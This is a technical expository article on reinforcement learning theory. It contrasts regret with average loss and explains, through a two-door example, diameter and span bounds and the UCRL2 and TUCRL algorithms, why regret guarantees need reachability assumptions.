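# Regret and average loss in reinforcement learning: why one needs reachable states and the other does not

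## An agent that learns in one unbroken run

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that choose actions in an environment, receive rewards, and change their behaviour to collect more reward. The agent usually does not know at first how the environment responds to its actions. It has to learn this by trying them, and in doing so it misses some reward that a fully informed agent would have collected.

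Regret is how much less reward the agent collects than an optimal policy would have from the same starting state. Average loss compares the agent with an optimal policy restarted from each state the agent visits, and averages the shortfalls. The choice between them matters most when the agent can make mistakes it cannot undo.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) and a reward function r(s,a) with values between 0 and 1. At each time step t = 0, 1, 2, ..., the agent observes its state s_t, picks an action a_t and receives the reward r(s_t,a_t). The environment then draws the next state s_{t+1} from the transition probabilities. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

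Jamieson, who teaches statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington, gives the example of a shop. The state is the stock on the shelves, the action is how much to order, and the reward is sales revenue minus the cost of ordering. Customers' demand is random. If the shopkeeper knew the distribution of demand, deciding how much to order would be purely a matter of computation, which is called planning. It becomes a learning problem when the shopkeeper knows the possible states and actions but not the probabilities, and can learn only by running the shop.

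### Policies, values and the effective horizon

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it takes the whole history, h_t = (s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, ..., s_t), and returns an action or a probability for each action. A stationary policy depends only on the current state.

The n-step value of a policy π from state s is the reward it can expect over the next n steps:

V^π_n(s) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + ... + γ^(n-1) r_(n-1) | s_0 = s ]

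Here γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and the value is the expected total reward, which lies between 0 and n. With γ below 1, later rewards count for less, and even an endless run has a value of at most 1/(1-γ). The optimal value V*_n(s) is the highest value that any policy can achieve from s. For endless discounted runs, Jamieson proves that some stationary policy is optimal from every state, even when compared with policies that remember the whole history. With a finite n, the best action can also depend on how many steps remain. For example, a shop should not restock the night before it closes for good.

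The quantity 1/(1-γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. At γ = 0.95 it is 20 steps, and those first 20 steps carry about 64% of the total weight. The rest fades slowly. Course notes from the University of Alberta work out how slowly: cutting the sum off after H steps changes it by at most γ^H/(1-γ), so an error below ε requires H of at least ln(1/(ε(1-γ)))/ln(1/γ). For γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01 that comes to 149 steps. (The Alberta notes give the name "effective horizon" to this longer, accuracy-dependent figure; Jamieson uses it for 1/(1-γ), and so do the sections that follow.)

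One can also read γ as a survival rate, with a 1-γ chance that the run ends at each step. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an agent that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95 would then have an expected lifetime of about two seconds. That seems an odd assumption about a machine that will run for years. With this γ, a permanent fall from reward 1 to reward 0 also counts for no more than 20 steps' worth of reward, however long the run lasts. The Alberta notes acknowledge that the discounted objective may not capture the real decision problem, and that its appeal is partly its simple mathematics.

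### A learning algorithm is also a policy

In the theory, a learning algorithm is itself a policy, not a separate procedure that searches among policies. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, define an algorithm as a policy that takes the agent's entire history as input at every step and returns an action. The doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that learning agents are not Markov. For example, a shopkeeper with twelve crates on the shelf may order differently on day 300 than on day 3, although the state is the same, because there are now 300 days of sales records to go on.

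The value of a learning algorithm A depends on the history as well as the state. V^A_n(h_t) is the reward that A can expect over the n steps after history h_t, including the effects of what it will learn and the reward it will lose while learning. An agent that has found an excellent routine therefore still has a low value if it is about to try something that loses a lot of reward out of ignorance. V*_n(s_t) is the optimum over all policies, including A, so V^A_n(h_t) can never exceed it, and the shortfall in expected value from the same state is never negative.

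### Episodes and resets

Much of the theory lets the agent start again. Experience comes in episodes of fixed length, and the agent is put back at the start after each one. Strehl and colleagues credit Fiechter's 1994 work with the first proof that efficient learning is possible. That work gave the agent an action that returned it to a fixed start state. Later algorithms worked without such an action.

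Engineers also use resets to train many agents now. In *ME-VLM* (2026), which describes a model trained to use tools, each training run starts in its own sandbox from a saved snapshot, and the system discards or resets the sandbox afterwards so nothing leaks into other runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on such training, treats this setup as essential for agents that operate websites. An exploring agent tries actions nobody anticipated, and on a live site it might press a real delete button thousands of times.

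All this assumes that the agent has a copy of its environment to practise on. An agent in a working shop has no such copy, and neither does a robot in a real kitchen. Marin Moreno, Brégère and Gaillard (2026), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints*, call resets often unrealistic in practice. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning after deployment, also says that deployed agents can rarely reset or revisit states. Without resets, the agent has one run, and each step begins where the last one ended.

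If some states are traps, the risk of getting stuck for good differs greatly between the two settings. Suppose each step carries a 0.1% risk of falling into a state with no way back. A 100-step episode then ends in the trap about 9.5% of the time, after which the agent gets a fresh start. In an unbroken run of 10,000 steps, the chance of avoiding the trap is about 1 in 22,000. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) sets out this argument in general form and tests it on simulated robots. In one experiment, a robot arm learned to move objects across a table. As the experimenters moved the target positions closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95 without resets, but stayed at zero with episodes.

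The difficulty of the task alone might have produced the same curve, so they also ran a version with a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended trapped. This is good evidence that the permanence of the fall produced the curve. But it doesn't show that every agent without resets must end up in a trap, because the arithmetic relies on the risk per step never shrinking toward zero. In a simpler navigation task, one agent that planned with a learned model of its surroundings fell into the trap while exploring, but its final policy passed the trap safely every time.

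The word "episode" is also used more loosely. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that some analyses only divide the timeline into stretches. They restart the comparison at the beginning of each stretch, from whatever state the agent is in, and reset nothing else.

### Learning decides where the agent can go

The simplest learning problem with rewards, the multi-armed bandit, effectively has no states. The agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. It has to divide its pulls between machines that have paid decently so far and machines it has rarely tried. A bad pull lowers only that round's payout, and every machine remains available however the agent explores.

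In an MDP, an action moves the agent as well as informing it, so trying an action to find out what it does may also determine which states the agent can ever reach again. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, contrast this with a program that learns to classify examples, whose guesses during training don't affect which examples arrive next. In reinforcement learning, they write, "learning and behaving are intertwined". A robot that knocks a cup off the table to see what happens learns something about table edges but loses the chance to learn more about handling that cup. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting design problem as collecting informative samples without sacrificing long-term performance. If every state remains reachable, the agent can at least spread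 the reward it loses to exploration over time.

### What a performance bound states

A performance bound is a theorem that caps the agent's shortfall in every environment of some class. The cap usually depends on the number of steps T, the number of states and actions, and perhaps on how the states are connected. The bound is meaningful because it covers every environment in the class, whereas an agent can easily do well in a single environment if its designer guessed that environment correctly in advance.

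Some bounds hold in expectation, which means that they cap the average shortfall over all possible runs. Others hold with high probability, so that for a chosen δ, say 0.01, the shortfall stays under the cap in at least 99% of runs. High-probability bounds are stronger only in some respects, although Strehl and Littman regard them as the stronger kind. An algorithm that loses nothing in 99 runs out of 100 and loses every reward in the remaining one satisfies a high-probability bound of zero at δ = 0.01, yet its expected shortfall is T/100, which grows without limit. Conversely, if shortfalls cannot be negative, an expected shortfall of 100 implies that at most one run in ten loses 1,000 or more. Irreversible mistakes tend to produce rare, total losses, so it is important to check which kind of bound a theorem offers.

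How the cap grows with T also matters. Growth is sublinear if the total shortfall divided by T goes to zero as T increases. The standard example is a total shortfall of √T, which is 100 at T = 10,000, or 0.01 per step. An agent that always loses 0.01 per step has also lost 100 by then. But after a million steps, the √T agent has lost 1,000 and the other has lost 10,000. The agent with the fixed loss has stopped improving, and its total grows linearly. Kosoy formally defines "learns the environment" as sublinear growth. Strehl and Littman observe that sublinear growth requires performance arbitrarily close to optimal, whereas other guarantees allow a fixed margin of error.

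Sublinear growth does not limit the size of the constants. Kaufmann's lecture slides, *Regret versus Sample Complexity*, cite a high-probability bound for learning in episodes that grows as the square root of H³ × states × actions × episodes, where H is the length of an episode. With 10 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, that expression equals 20,000 after 10,000 episodes. This is 2 units of reward per episode out of a possible 10, before including the constant that the notation leaves out.

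### The two-door example

One small environment will serve as a test case from here on. The agent stands before two doors, left and right. Behind one of them is a room that pays reward 1 at every step for ever, and behind the other a room that pays 0 for ever. Neither room has an exit. If the left door is the good one, the MDP looks like this:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
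| Start | Left door | 1 | Good room |
| Start | Right door | 0 | Bad room |
| Good room | Either | 1 | Good room |
| Bad room | Either | 0 | Bad room |

In a mirror-image environment, the right door is the good one, so the first two rows swap their rewards and next states. The agent knows it is in one of the two environments but can't tell which at the start. The transitions are deterministic. Only the choice at t = 0 has any effect, and the agent learns from the first reward which environment it is in.

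The two-door example simplifies one in Strehl and Littman, where the first action leads into one of two disconnected state spaces, one with generally large rewards and the other with generally small ones. Kosoy uses a similar example, in which the agent collects reward 1 for as long as it keeps choosing the safe action. The fatal action remains available at every step, whereas the danger in the two-door example ends after the first move.

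Suppose an agent opens the wrong door, then does as well as possible in the bad room. To grade it, we need a comparator, which consists of a policy and the state where that policy starts. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (Kawaguchi, 2016) describes two candidates, both of which use an optimal policy. The remaining choice is whether that policy should start in front of the doors, where the agent once stood, or in the room where the agent is now.

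## Regret: comparison with an optimal policy from the starting state

Regret puts the optimal policy back in front of the doors. Kawaguchi defines the expected T-step regret of a learning algorithm A as the difference between two values from the same starting state:

Regret_T(A) = V*_T(s_0) - V^A_T(s_0)

(The sums here contain T rewards, from t = 0 to T-1, while Kawaguchi's contain T+1.) If an optimal policy can expect 900 units of reward over T steps and the agent can expect 840, the agent's regret is 60. Regret includes all the reward the agent loses while learning. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner contrast this with work that evaluates only the learned policy, not the rewards collected while learning it.

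### Two runs that drift apart

The agent and the optimal policy start in the same state, s_0 = s*_0. The agent then passes through states s_1, s_2, and so on, while the optimal policy follows its own sequence s*_1, s*_2, and so on. At t = 500, regret compares the reward available to the agent in s_500 with the reward the optimal policy would get in s*_500, which may be a very different state.

Suppose a new shopkeeper orders too little stock for a month and the regular customers go elsewhere. By day 100 the shopkeeper has learned to order perfectly for the customers who remain. Regret still grows that day, and keeps growing unless the regulars come back, because regret compares the shop with one that never lost them.

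Regret therefore combines the reward lost by choosing badly in a given state with the reward lost by being in a worse state than the optimal policy would have reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) similarly splits regret in its proofs into an action-based part and a state-based part. In the two-door example, both actions do the same thing in the bad room, so an agent there can't make any more bad choices, and all of its regret after the first step comes from being in that room.

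### The undiscounted form

Most regret theorems use a slightly different formula, without discounting. Auer and colleagues define total regret after T steps as

Tρ* - (r_0 + r_1 + ... + r_(T-1))

where ρ* is the best long-run average reward, meaning the highest reward per step that any policy can sustain as the run goes on for ever. The advantage is that ρ* is a single number for the whole environment, whereas V*_T(s_0) changes with T and with the starting state.

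This only works if ρ* is the same from every state. That is true in a communicating environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other, but not in the two-door example, where the best average is 1 from the start and 0 from the bad room. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) therefore defines the benchmark as a function of the starting state, so an agent that has opened the wrong door is still compared with an average of 1.

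How far apart are the two forms? In a footnote, Auer and colleagues give the answer for communicating environments: the best expected T-step reward equals Tρ* plus a term of order D, where D is the diameter, the largest expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another. A short argument, with γ = 1, shows why:

1. From any state s, an agent can first travel to any other state s' and then act as if it had started there. The trip takes at most D steps on average, so the agent misses at most D units of reward. Hence V*_T(s) and V*_T(s') differ by at most D. (Auer and colleagues use this step in their own proof.)
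2. Take an endless run of a policy that achieves ρ*, and cut it into blocks of T steps. No block can have an expected reward above the highest V*_T of any state, so Tρ* is at most that highest value.
3. Now take an agent that plays the best T-step policy over and over. It expects at least the lowest V*_T of any state in every block, so Tρ* is at least that lowest value.

Tρ* and V*_T(s_0) both lie between the lowest and highest values of V*_T across starting states, which differ by at most D. With D = 100 and a million steps, measuring regret against one instead of the other changes the expected regret by at most 0.0001 per step.

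In short runs the difference can be large. *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Liu and Su, 2020) describes an environment with a poor region and a rich region, joined by a chain of N low-reward states. Suppose the rewards are rescaled so that each step gives up to 0.5 in the poor region, up to 1 in the rich region and nothing in the chain, and that the agent starts in the poor region with N = 1,000. If T is 500, the best policy is to stay there and collect 250, so an agent that does this has zero T-step regret. But ρ* is 1, so the undiscounted formula gives a regret of 250. The formula compares the agent with a policy that has unlimited time to make up the reward lost in crossing. Over a million steps, crossing loses only about 1,000 units of reward, and the two forms nearly agree.

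The error can also be in the opposite direction. In an environment where the reward alternates between 1 and 0 whatever the agent does, ρ* is 0.5. An agent that starts in the state with reward 1 and stops after one step has an undiscounted regret of -0.5, whereas expected T-step regret is never negative.

### Why no algorithm can guarantee low regret at the two doors

Here γ = 1, and the agent's task is to do well whichever door is good. Suppose a fair coin flip determines the good door before the run begins.

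1. At t = 0 the agent has seen no rewards and no transitions, and the starting state looks the same in both environments. So its probability of choosing the left door, call it p, is the same in both.
2. An optimal policy opens the good door and collects T.
3. If the left door is the good one, the agent collects T with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its expected regret is (1-p)T.
4. If the right door is the good one, its expected regret is pT.
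5. The two regrets add up to T. Averaged over the coin, the expected regret is exactly T/2 for every algorithm, and in at least one of the environments it must be T/2 or more.

| Algorithm | Regret if left is good | Regret if right is good |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | T |
| Left with probability 0.8 | 0.2T | 0.8T |
| Fair coin | 0.5T | 0.5T |
| Always right | T | 0 |

Osband and Van Roy state the same bound for the "heaven and hell" problem and note that it holds even if the agent knows the whole structure of the environment except which door is which. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes more generally that no class containing both of these environments is learnable, where "learnable" means that some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in every environment of the class.

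Regret per step stays at 0.5 whether T is ten or ten million. The agent knows everything about its environment after a single step, but by then it has already made the only choice that matters.

More computation doesn't help either. An agent with unlimited computing power could calculate the expected reward behind each door exactly, but it would find that both are T/2.

Randomising reduces the worst-case expected regret from T to T/2, which is still linear, and the regret in any individual run is either 0 or T. Randomising does not improve high-probability bounds. In at least one of the two environments, the agent opens the wrong door with probability 1/2 or more, so any regret bound that holds with probability greater than 1/2 in both environments must be at least T, and a bound of T already holds for every agent.

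Suppose instead that the agent chooses between two slot machines, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. It starts with the same ignorance and learns the same thing from its first reward. The only difference is that it can now switch machines. If it picks its first machine by coin flip and then plays the paying one, its total expected regret is 0.5 however long it plays, rather than T/2.

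### How far the result extends

The argument from the two-door example also works with more doors or closer rewards. If only one of k doors is good, then for any agent there is an environment in which it finds the good door with probability at most 1/k, so its expected regret is at least (1 - 1/k)T. With two doors whose rooms pay 1 and 0.99 instead of 1 and 0, the bound shrinks to 0.005T, which may be tolerable in practice but is still linear in T.

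If both rooms give the same reward, the bound disappears, although the agent still can't leave. So one-way doors are not enough to cause linear regret. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls a multichain environment "irrecoverable" if its parts differ in the best average reward they allow, and argues that sublinear regret is then impossible. This is true for an agent that starts with no relevant knowledge. But with a reliable sign on the good door, the agent could have zero regret even though the environment would still be irrecoverable. Sublinear regret is impossible only if the difference in reward is permanent and the agent can't see it before committing itself.

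Partial knowledge isn't enough to stop expected regret from growing linearly. If the agent is rightly 99% confident that the left door is the good one, it should open that door, but its expected regret after T steps is still 0.01T, or 10,000 units after a million steps.

The agent could solve this problem if it could ask a mentor before choosing. Plaut and colleagues study agents that can do this in multichain environments, and they measure regret against the mentor. In the two-door example, one question to a mentor who knows where the doors lead reduces the regret to zero. Their general result covers infinitely many states and gives an algorithm whose regret and number of questions both grow sublinearly, provided that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the mentor supplies the information that the agent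 otherwise lacks.

Another option is to weaken the benchmark. Kearns and Singh (2002) do this in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* when they extend their undiscounted results to multichain environments. They rate each policy by its long-run average from the worst starting state, and require the agent to compete with the highest rating. Their theorem then holds, but the guarantee can become very weak. In the two-door example, the worst starting state is the bad room, where every policy averages 0, so every agent meets the benchmark.

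One could also object that regret is unfair in such cases. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* uses the same heaven-and-hell example and suggests counting the wrong first choice as one wrong decision rather than T lost rewards, since the agent had too little information to choose correctly. The objection has some merit, because regret averaged over the coin is the same for the most sophisticated learner and an agent that never learns anything, so it can't be used to rank them here. But the agent still loses T rewards, and someone deciding whether to let it near the doors will want to know that.

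### Early mistakes under discounting

So far, mistakes have been final because the agent couldn't get back, but when the discount factor γ is below 1, they can be final even if the agent can return to every state.

Suppose, for example, that the bad room now has an exit to the good room. An agent that opens the wrong door collects nothing for its first ten steps and 1 per step after that, in the good room. Another door leads from the good room back to the start, so every state is reachable from every other.

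Without discounting, the wrong door costs ten units. Over 10,000 steps that is 0.1% of the optimal total, and the share keeps falling as the run gets longer. With γ = 0.95, an optimal policy has a value of 20 over an endless run. The ten missed rewards were worth

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + ... + 0.95⁹ = (1 - 0.95¹⁰)/0.05 ≈ 8.03

or 40% of the optimum. This share never falls, no matter how long the agent goes on. The same coin-flip argument as before shows that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 4.0 in one of the two environments.

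The agent never recovers the rewards it missed, with or without discounting. Without discounting, the total it is compared with grows until the loss is a tiny fraction of it, but with discounting the total stays the same size and the earliest rewards make up most of it.

Discounting also makes sublinear growth useless as a test. At γ = 0.95 no algorithm can have regret above 20, so every algorithm has sublinear regret, including one stuck forever in the original bad room. A meaningful target would be regret below some small ε, and the example shows that an agent can miss it on its first move.

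The target is hard to meet even without an unlucky first move. At γ = 0.95, an agent that must get at least 90% of the optimal value in an environment like this one can go only two steps without reward, because a third brings the loss to 14%. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, trying every action once in every state takes at least 40 steps, and the first 40 steps carry 87% of the total weight. Raising γ to 0.999 eases the problem by allowing about 105 steps without reward, but the problem returns in larger environments.

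Because of this difficulty, Kearns and Singh rejected near-optimal discounted return from the initial state as a goal. They write that a learning algorithm can recover from its "youthful mistakes" when there is no discounting, because the return is an average over the whole run, but that it can't when there is. Strehl and Littman, who report this reasoning, add that early mistakes are inevitable when the agent doesn't know the environment at first. An agent may avoid them in some runs by guessing right, but a guarantee has to cover the environments in which it guesses wrong.

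A reachability assumption can therefore make low undiscounted regret achievable, but not low discounted regret measured from the start. The problem with discounting also arises later in a run. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls an environment recoverable if the loss in optimal value from time t onwards, caused by acting badly up to t, goes to zero as t grows. In the modified example, an agent that has just gone through the wrong door faces nine steps without reward. At γ = 0.95, its optimal value is then 37% lower than in the good room, whether t is 3 or 3,000. The environment therefore isn't recoverable, even though every state is reachable. It would be recoverable if the effective horizon grew over time, because nine steps would then be a shrinking fraction of that horizon.

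Kearns and Singh settle for a different goal in the discounted case. After a number of steps polynomial in the effective horizon, the number of states and the required accuracy, the algorithm should have a policy that is within ε of optimal from its current state, with discounting restarted there. This goal carries over unchanged to multichain environments. In the original two-door example, an agent in the bad room meets it immediately because the optimal value there is 0.

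## Reachability assumptions and what they do in a regret bound

A theorem that guarantees sublinear regret for a class of environments must exclude pairs like the two-door example from that class. It usually does this with a reachability assumption, which requires that the agent can get back from every state it may enter to the states that matter for high reward. The assumption also adds a number to the bound, usually a travel time, which limits how much reward the agent can lose from a single mistake.

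### Four classes of environment

In an ergodic environment, every policy eventually reaches every state from any other, so the agent can't avoid any part of the environment. In a communicating environment, some policy leads from each state to each other state, but the agent has to pick the right one. A weakly communicating environment may also contain states that every policy eventually leaves for good. In a multichain environment, some states may be unreachable from others, so the agent may make choices it can't undo.

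Two rooms are enough to illustrate all four. The good room pays 1 per step and the bad room pays 0.

| Layout | Class | Diameter | Best long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor: pushing off moves the agent to the other room with probability 0.9, and holding on still lets it slide there with probability 0.1 | Ergodic | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Open doorway between the rooms: the agent can stay or walk through | Communicating | 1 | 1 |
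| The same doorway, plus an entrance hall that leads into either room, with no way back to the hall | Weakly communicating | Infinite | 1 |
| An entrance hall that leads into either room, and no exits from the rooms (the two-door example) | Multichain | Infinite | 1 from the hall or the good room, 0 from the bad room |

In the first three layouts, the best long-run average is the same from every state, so the undiscounted regret formula has a single benchmark. An agent that takes a wrong turn in the hall loses only a step or two if a doorway joins the rooms, but can never recover if there is none. Yu and Heidt (2026) make the same distinction in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, saying that in communicating and weakly communicating environments "mistakes can always be undone", apart from temporary losses. Their counterexample is a robot that drives down a steep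 slope and can't climb back up.

Much of the literature uses "multichain" more broadly. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) applies it to any environment in which at least one policy can settle into separate regions depending on where it starts. By that definition, even the two rooms with an open doorway are multichain, because an agent that always stays put never changes rooms. Here the word refers only to environments where the separation can be unavoidable.

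### The diameter limits the cost of a mistake

The diameter has the formula

D = max over s ≠ s' of min over π of E[ τ_π(s → s') ]

where τ_π(s → s') is the number of steps that policy π takes to reach s' for the first time from s. For each pair of states, one finds the fastest policy, and D is the travel time of the worst pair. In a corridor of 50 rooms where each move takes one step, D is 49. If each attempt to move succeeds only half the time, D is 98.

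As the comparison of the two regret formulas showed, optimal values in two states differ by at most D, because the agent can walk from the worse state to the better one. Auer and colleagues conclude that exploration which leads into a bad part of the environment costs about D. One can make this exact. Suppose n steps remain:

1. The best action yields at most 1 unit of reward now, plus the highest value of V*_(n-1) in any state.
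2. The worst action yields at least 0 now, plus the lowest value of V*_(n-1) in any state.
3. These highest and lowest values differ by at most D, so no action gap is larger than D + 1.

An agent that makes k bad choices and otherwise acts optimally therefore has an expected regret of at most k(D + 1), however long the run lasts. One can then prove a regret bound by bounding how often and how badly the agent chooses wrongly. If the diameter is infinite, one bad choice can lead to a regret of T.

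A finite diameter can still be too large for a regret bound to be useful. Suppose the bad room in the two-door example returns the agent to the doors with probability q at each step, and the agent can also walk back from the good room. This environment is communicating, with D = 1 + 1/q, and an agent that opens the wrong door loses 1 + 1/q rewards on average in a long run. At q = 0.01 that is 101 rewards, or about 1% of what an optimal policy collects in 10,000 steps. At q = 0.000001, the agent has about a 1% chance of getting out within those 10,000 steps. Its regret is then nearly the same as if the bad room had no exit, even though every mistake is reversible in principle.

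### How UCRL2 explores

UCRL2, the algorithm of Auer and colleagues, acts as if it were in the best environment that its data still allow. This approach is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. UCRL2 works in stretches that its designers call episodes, although nothing resets between them:

1. It counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state, N(s,a), and how often each next state followed.
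2. It keeps every environment whose transition probabilities lie close enough to the observed frequencies. For each state and action, the absolute differences may add up to at most √(14 S log(2At/δ) / N(s,a)), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The margin therefore halves when the number of tries quadruples.
3. Among these plausible environments, it finds the one with the highest achievable long-run average, along with a policy that is nearly optimal there.
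4. It follows this policy until the agent has taken some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together. Then it starts again from the counts.

The policy tends to try actions the agent has rarely taken, because their wide margins leave room for a very good outcome. If the outcome is disappointing, the margin shrinks and the agent moves on. The algorithm deliberately sends the agent into parts of the environment it knows little about, which is reasonable only if the agent can come back.

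### Where the diameter enters the proof

The proof sketch by Auer and colleagues treats the rewards as known and assumes that the true environment is among the plausible ones, which holds with high probability. Let ρ̃ be the long-run average in the optimistic environment, p̃ its transition probabilities, and u(s) the value that planning in it assigns to state s. The argument for one episode, leaving out small terms, runs as follows:

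1. The true environment is plausible, so ρ̃ is at least as high as ρ*. The regret in the episode is therefore at most the sum of ρ̃ - r_t over its steps.
2. Under the chosen policy, the optimistic values satisfy ρ̃ - r(s) = Σ p̃(s'|s) u(s') - u(s). If a step pays less than the average, the next state must on average be more valuable, to make up for it.
3. The agent moves according to the true probabilities p. So one splits the right-hand side into Σ (p̃ - p)(s'|s) u(s') and Σ p(s'|s) u(s') - u(s). The latter is the expected change in u during a real step. Over a run these changes largely cancel, leaving a total of order D√T.
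4. The remaining term, Σ (p̃ - p) u, is at most the total error in the transition probabilities multiplied by the range of u, which is its highest value minus its lowest. This range is at most D.

The walking argument also limits the range here. The optimistic planner can choose any plausible transition probabilities, including the true ones, so it can travel between states at least as fast as a real agent.

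Step 4 makes D a factor in the main term of the bound. Suppose an action can lead to a good state or a bad one, and the agent overestimates the chance of the good state by one percentage point. If D is 100, the two states differ in value by at most 100, so the error reduces reward by at most one unit each time the agent takes the action. In the two-door example, the difference in value has no such limit. Planning n steps ahead gives the good room a value of n and the bad room a value of 0, so even a small error about where a door leads is multiplied by the length of the run.

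The last step of the proof is to sum the errors. Each visit to a state and action contributes an error of about √(S/N(s,a)), and over all visits to that pair these sum to about √(S·N(s,a)). There are SA pairs and T visits, and the total is largest when the visits are spread evenly across the pairs. That gives √S · √(SAT), or S√(AT), and multiplying by D gives DS√(AT).

### How large the bounds are

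The theorem states that, with probability at least 1-δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most a constant times DS√(AT log(T/δ)), for every starting state and every T above 1. This bound is sublinear in T, but it can be uninformative until T is very large. With D = 100, S = 10 and A = 2, and ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the bound is 1,000 · √(2T). Regret cannot exceed T, so the bound is informative only once T passes 2 million. To guarantee regret of at most 0.1 per step, T must reach 200 million.

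*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) quotes a version of the bound for expected regret that includes the omitted factors, a constant of 34 and a logarithm of 3T². With these factors, the threshold of 2 million steps becomes roughly 120 billion if any action may lead to any state. These are worst-case figures, and the algorithm may learn much faster in a particular environment.

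Auer and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For any algorithm, any S and A of at least 10, any large enough D and any T of at least DSA, there is an environment in which the expected regret is at least a constant times √(DSAT). The environment contains pairs of states, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. Every action in the reward-1 state leads to the reward-0 state with probability δ = 10/D. Every action in the reward-0 state leads to the reward-1 state with probability δ, except for one action in one pair, which does so with probability δ + ε.

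With D = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the agent has to distinguish a probability of 0.011 from 0.010. The good action raises the long-run average from 0.5 to about 0.52, but the agent needs on the order of 10,000 tries of each action to identify it. The environment contains about S/2 such pairs, and the agent has to repeat the search in each. As D grows, transitions become rarer and the agent learns less from each try. A bound that covers all environments with a given diameter must therefore depend somewhat on travel time. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(DS), about 32 in the example with D = 100 and S = 10.

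### From the diameter to the span

The entrance hall makes the diameter infinite, because nobody can return to it, yet it does no lasting harm. In 2009, Bartlett and Tewari, in *REGAL*, dealt with such cases by replacing the diameter with the span of the bias function. The bias h*(s) measures how much more or less total reward an optimal policy collects from state s than its long-run rate would suggest. It satisfies the equation

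ρ* + h*(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + Σ p(s'|s,a) h*(s') ]

and its span is its highest value minus its lowest. The span is thus the largest advantage that one starting state has over another.

Their example has two states. The agent starts in one that gives a reward of 1-α per step, and one of its actions moves it with probability ε to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. If α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the move takes 100 steps on average and the agent loses 0.1 on each, so the span is 10. The diameter is infinite because the agent can't go back, but this doesn't hurt the agent because the second state is better. Bartlett and Tewari prove that the span never exceeds the time it takes to reach the best state from the state farthest from it, and that this time never exceeds the diameter.

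Their algorithm penalises plausible environments with a large span, and its regret is of order span · S√(AT) in any weakly communicating environment. But setting the penalty correctly requires knowing in advance how often the agent will visit each state during an episode. The version that can be written as a working procedure needs an upper limit on the span as an input, and this limit replaces the span in the bound. Another version was meant to need no such knowledge, but Fruit and colleagues found a major flaw in its proof.

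Bartlett and Tewari claimed a lower bound that grew in direct proportion to the time needed to reach the best state. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the proof counts the same loss more than once. If an agent falls into a poor state that takes 100 steps to leave, it loses 100 rewards, one at each step. A proof that counts all 100 when the agent makes the mistake must count nothing during the recovery. Osband and Van Roy conjectured that √(DSAT) is the true order, and later algorithms have reached it for long runs.

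### When the agent doesn't know what is reachable

Designers often define states that can't occur. In Breakout, for example, a game that starts with a full brick wall never produces a wall that is intact except for a hole in the middle, even though an image of one looks like a valid state. In a standard simulated taxi problem, 100 of the 500 combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination are unreachable. UCRL2 assigns the maximum reward to states it has never visited and keeps exploring to reach them. In the taxi experiment by Fruit and colleagues, this made its regret grow linearly, and the problem disappeared when they removed the unreachable states.

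The TUCRL algorithm assumes that an action in a given state doesn't lead to an unseen state if, by time t, the agent has tried it there more than about √(t/(SA)) times without reaching one. With S = 10 states and A = 2 actions, the threshold after a million steps is about 224 tries. Because the threshold keeps rising, TUCRL occasionally drops this assumption and treats the transition as possible again. In an experiment, TUCRL learned the taxi problem with the unreachable states included. The experiment used confidence margins 100 times narrower than the theory prescribes, so it is evidence for the mechanism but not for the size of the bound.

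The only diameter in the regret bound is D_C, the diameter of the part of the environment that the agent can move around in. The bound's main term is of order D_C · √(T), times factors that depend on the number of states S and the number of actions A. A fixed term of order D_C² S³ A accounts for the early phase, and it equals 20 million in the running example.

Fruit and colleagues describe TUCRL as suitable for any finite MDP, but the theorem assumes that the agent starts in a communicating part of the environment. In the multichain case, this means the agent must be able to return to the start from every state it can reach. The two-door example violates the assumption because the agent can enter either room but can't get back from it. TUCRL handles states the agent can never enter, which is a different problem from states it can never leave. The case where the agent starts in an entrance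 hall also remained open.

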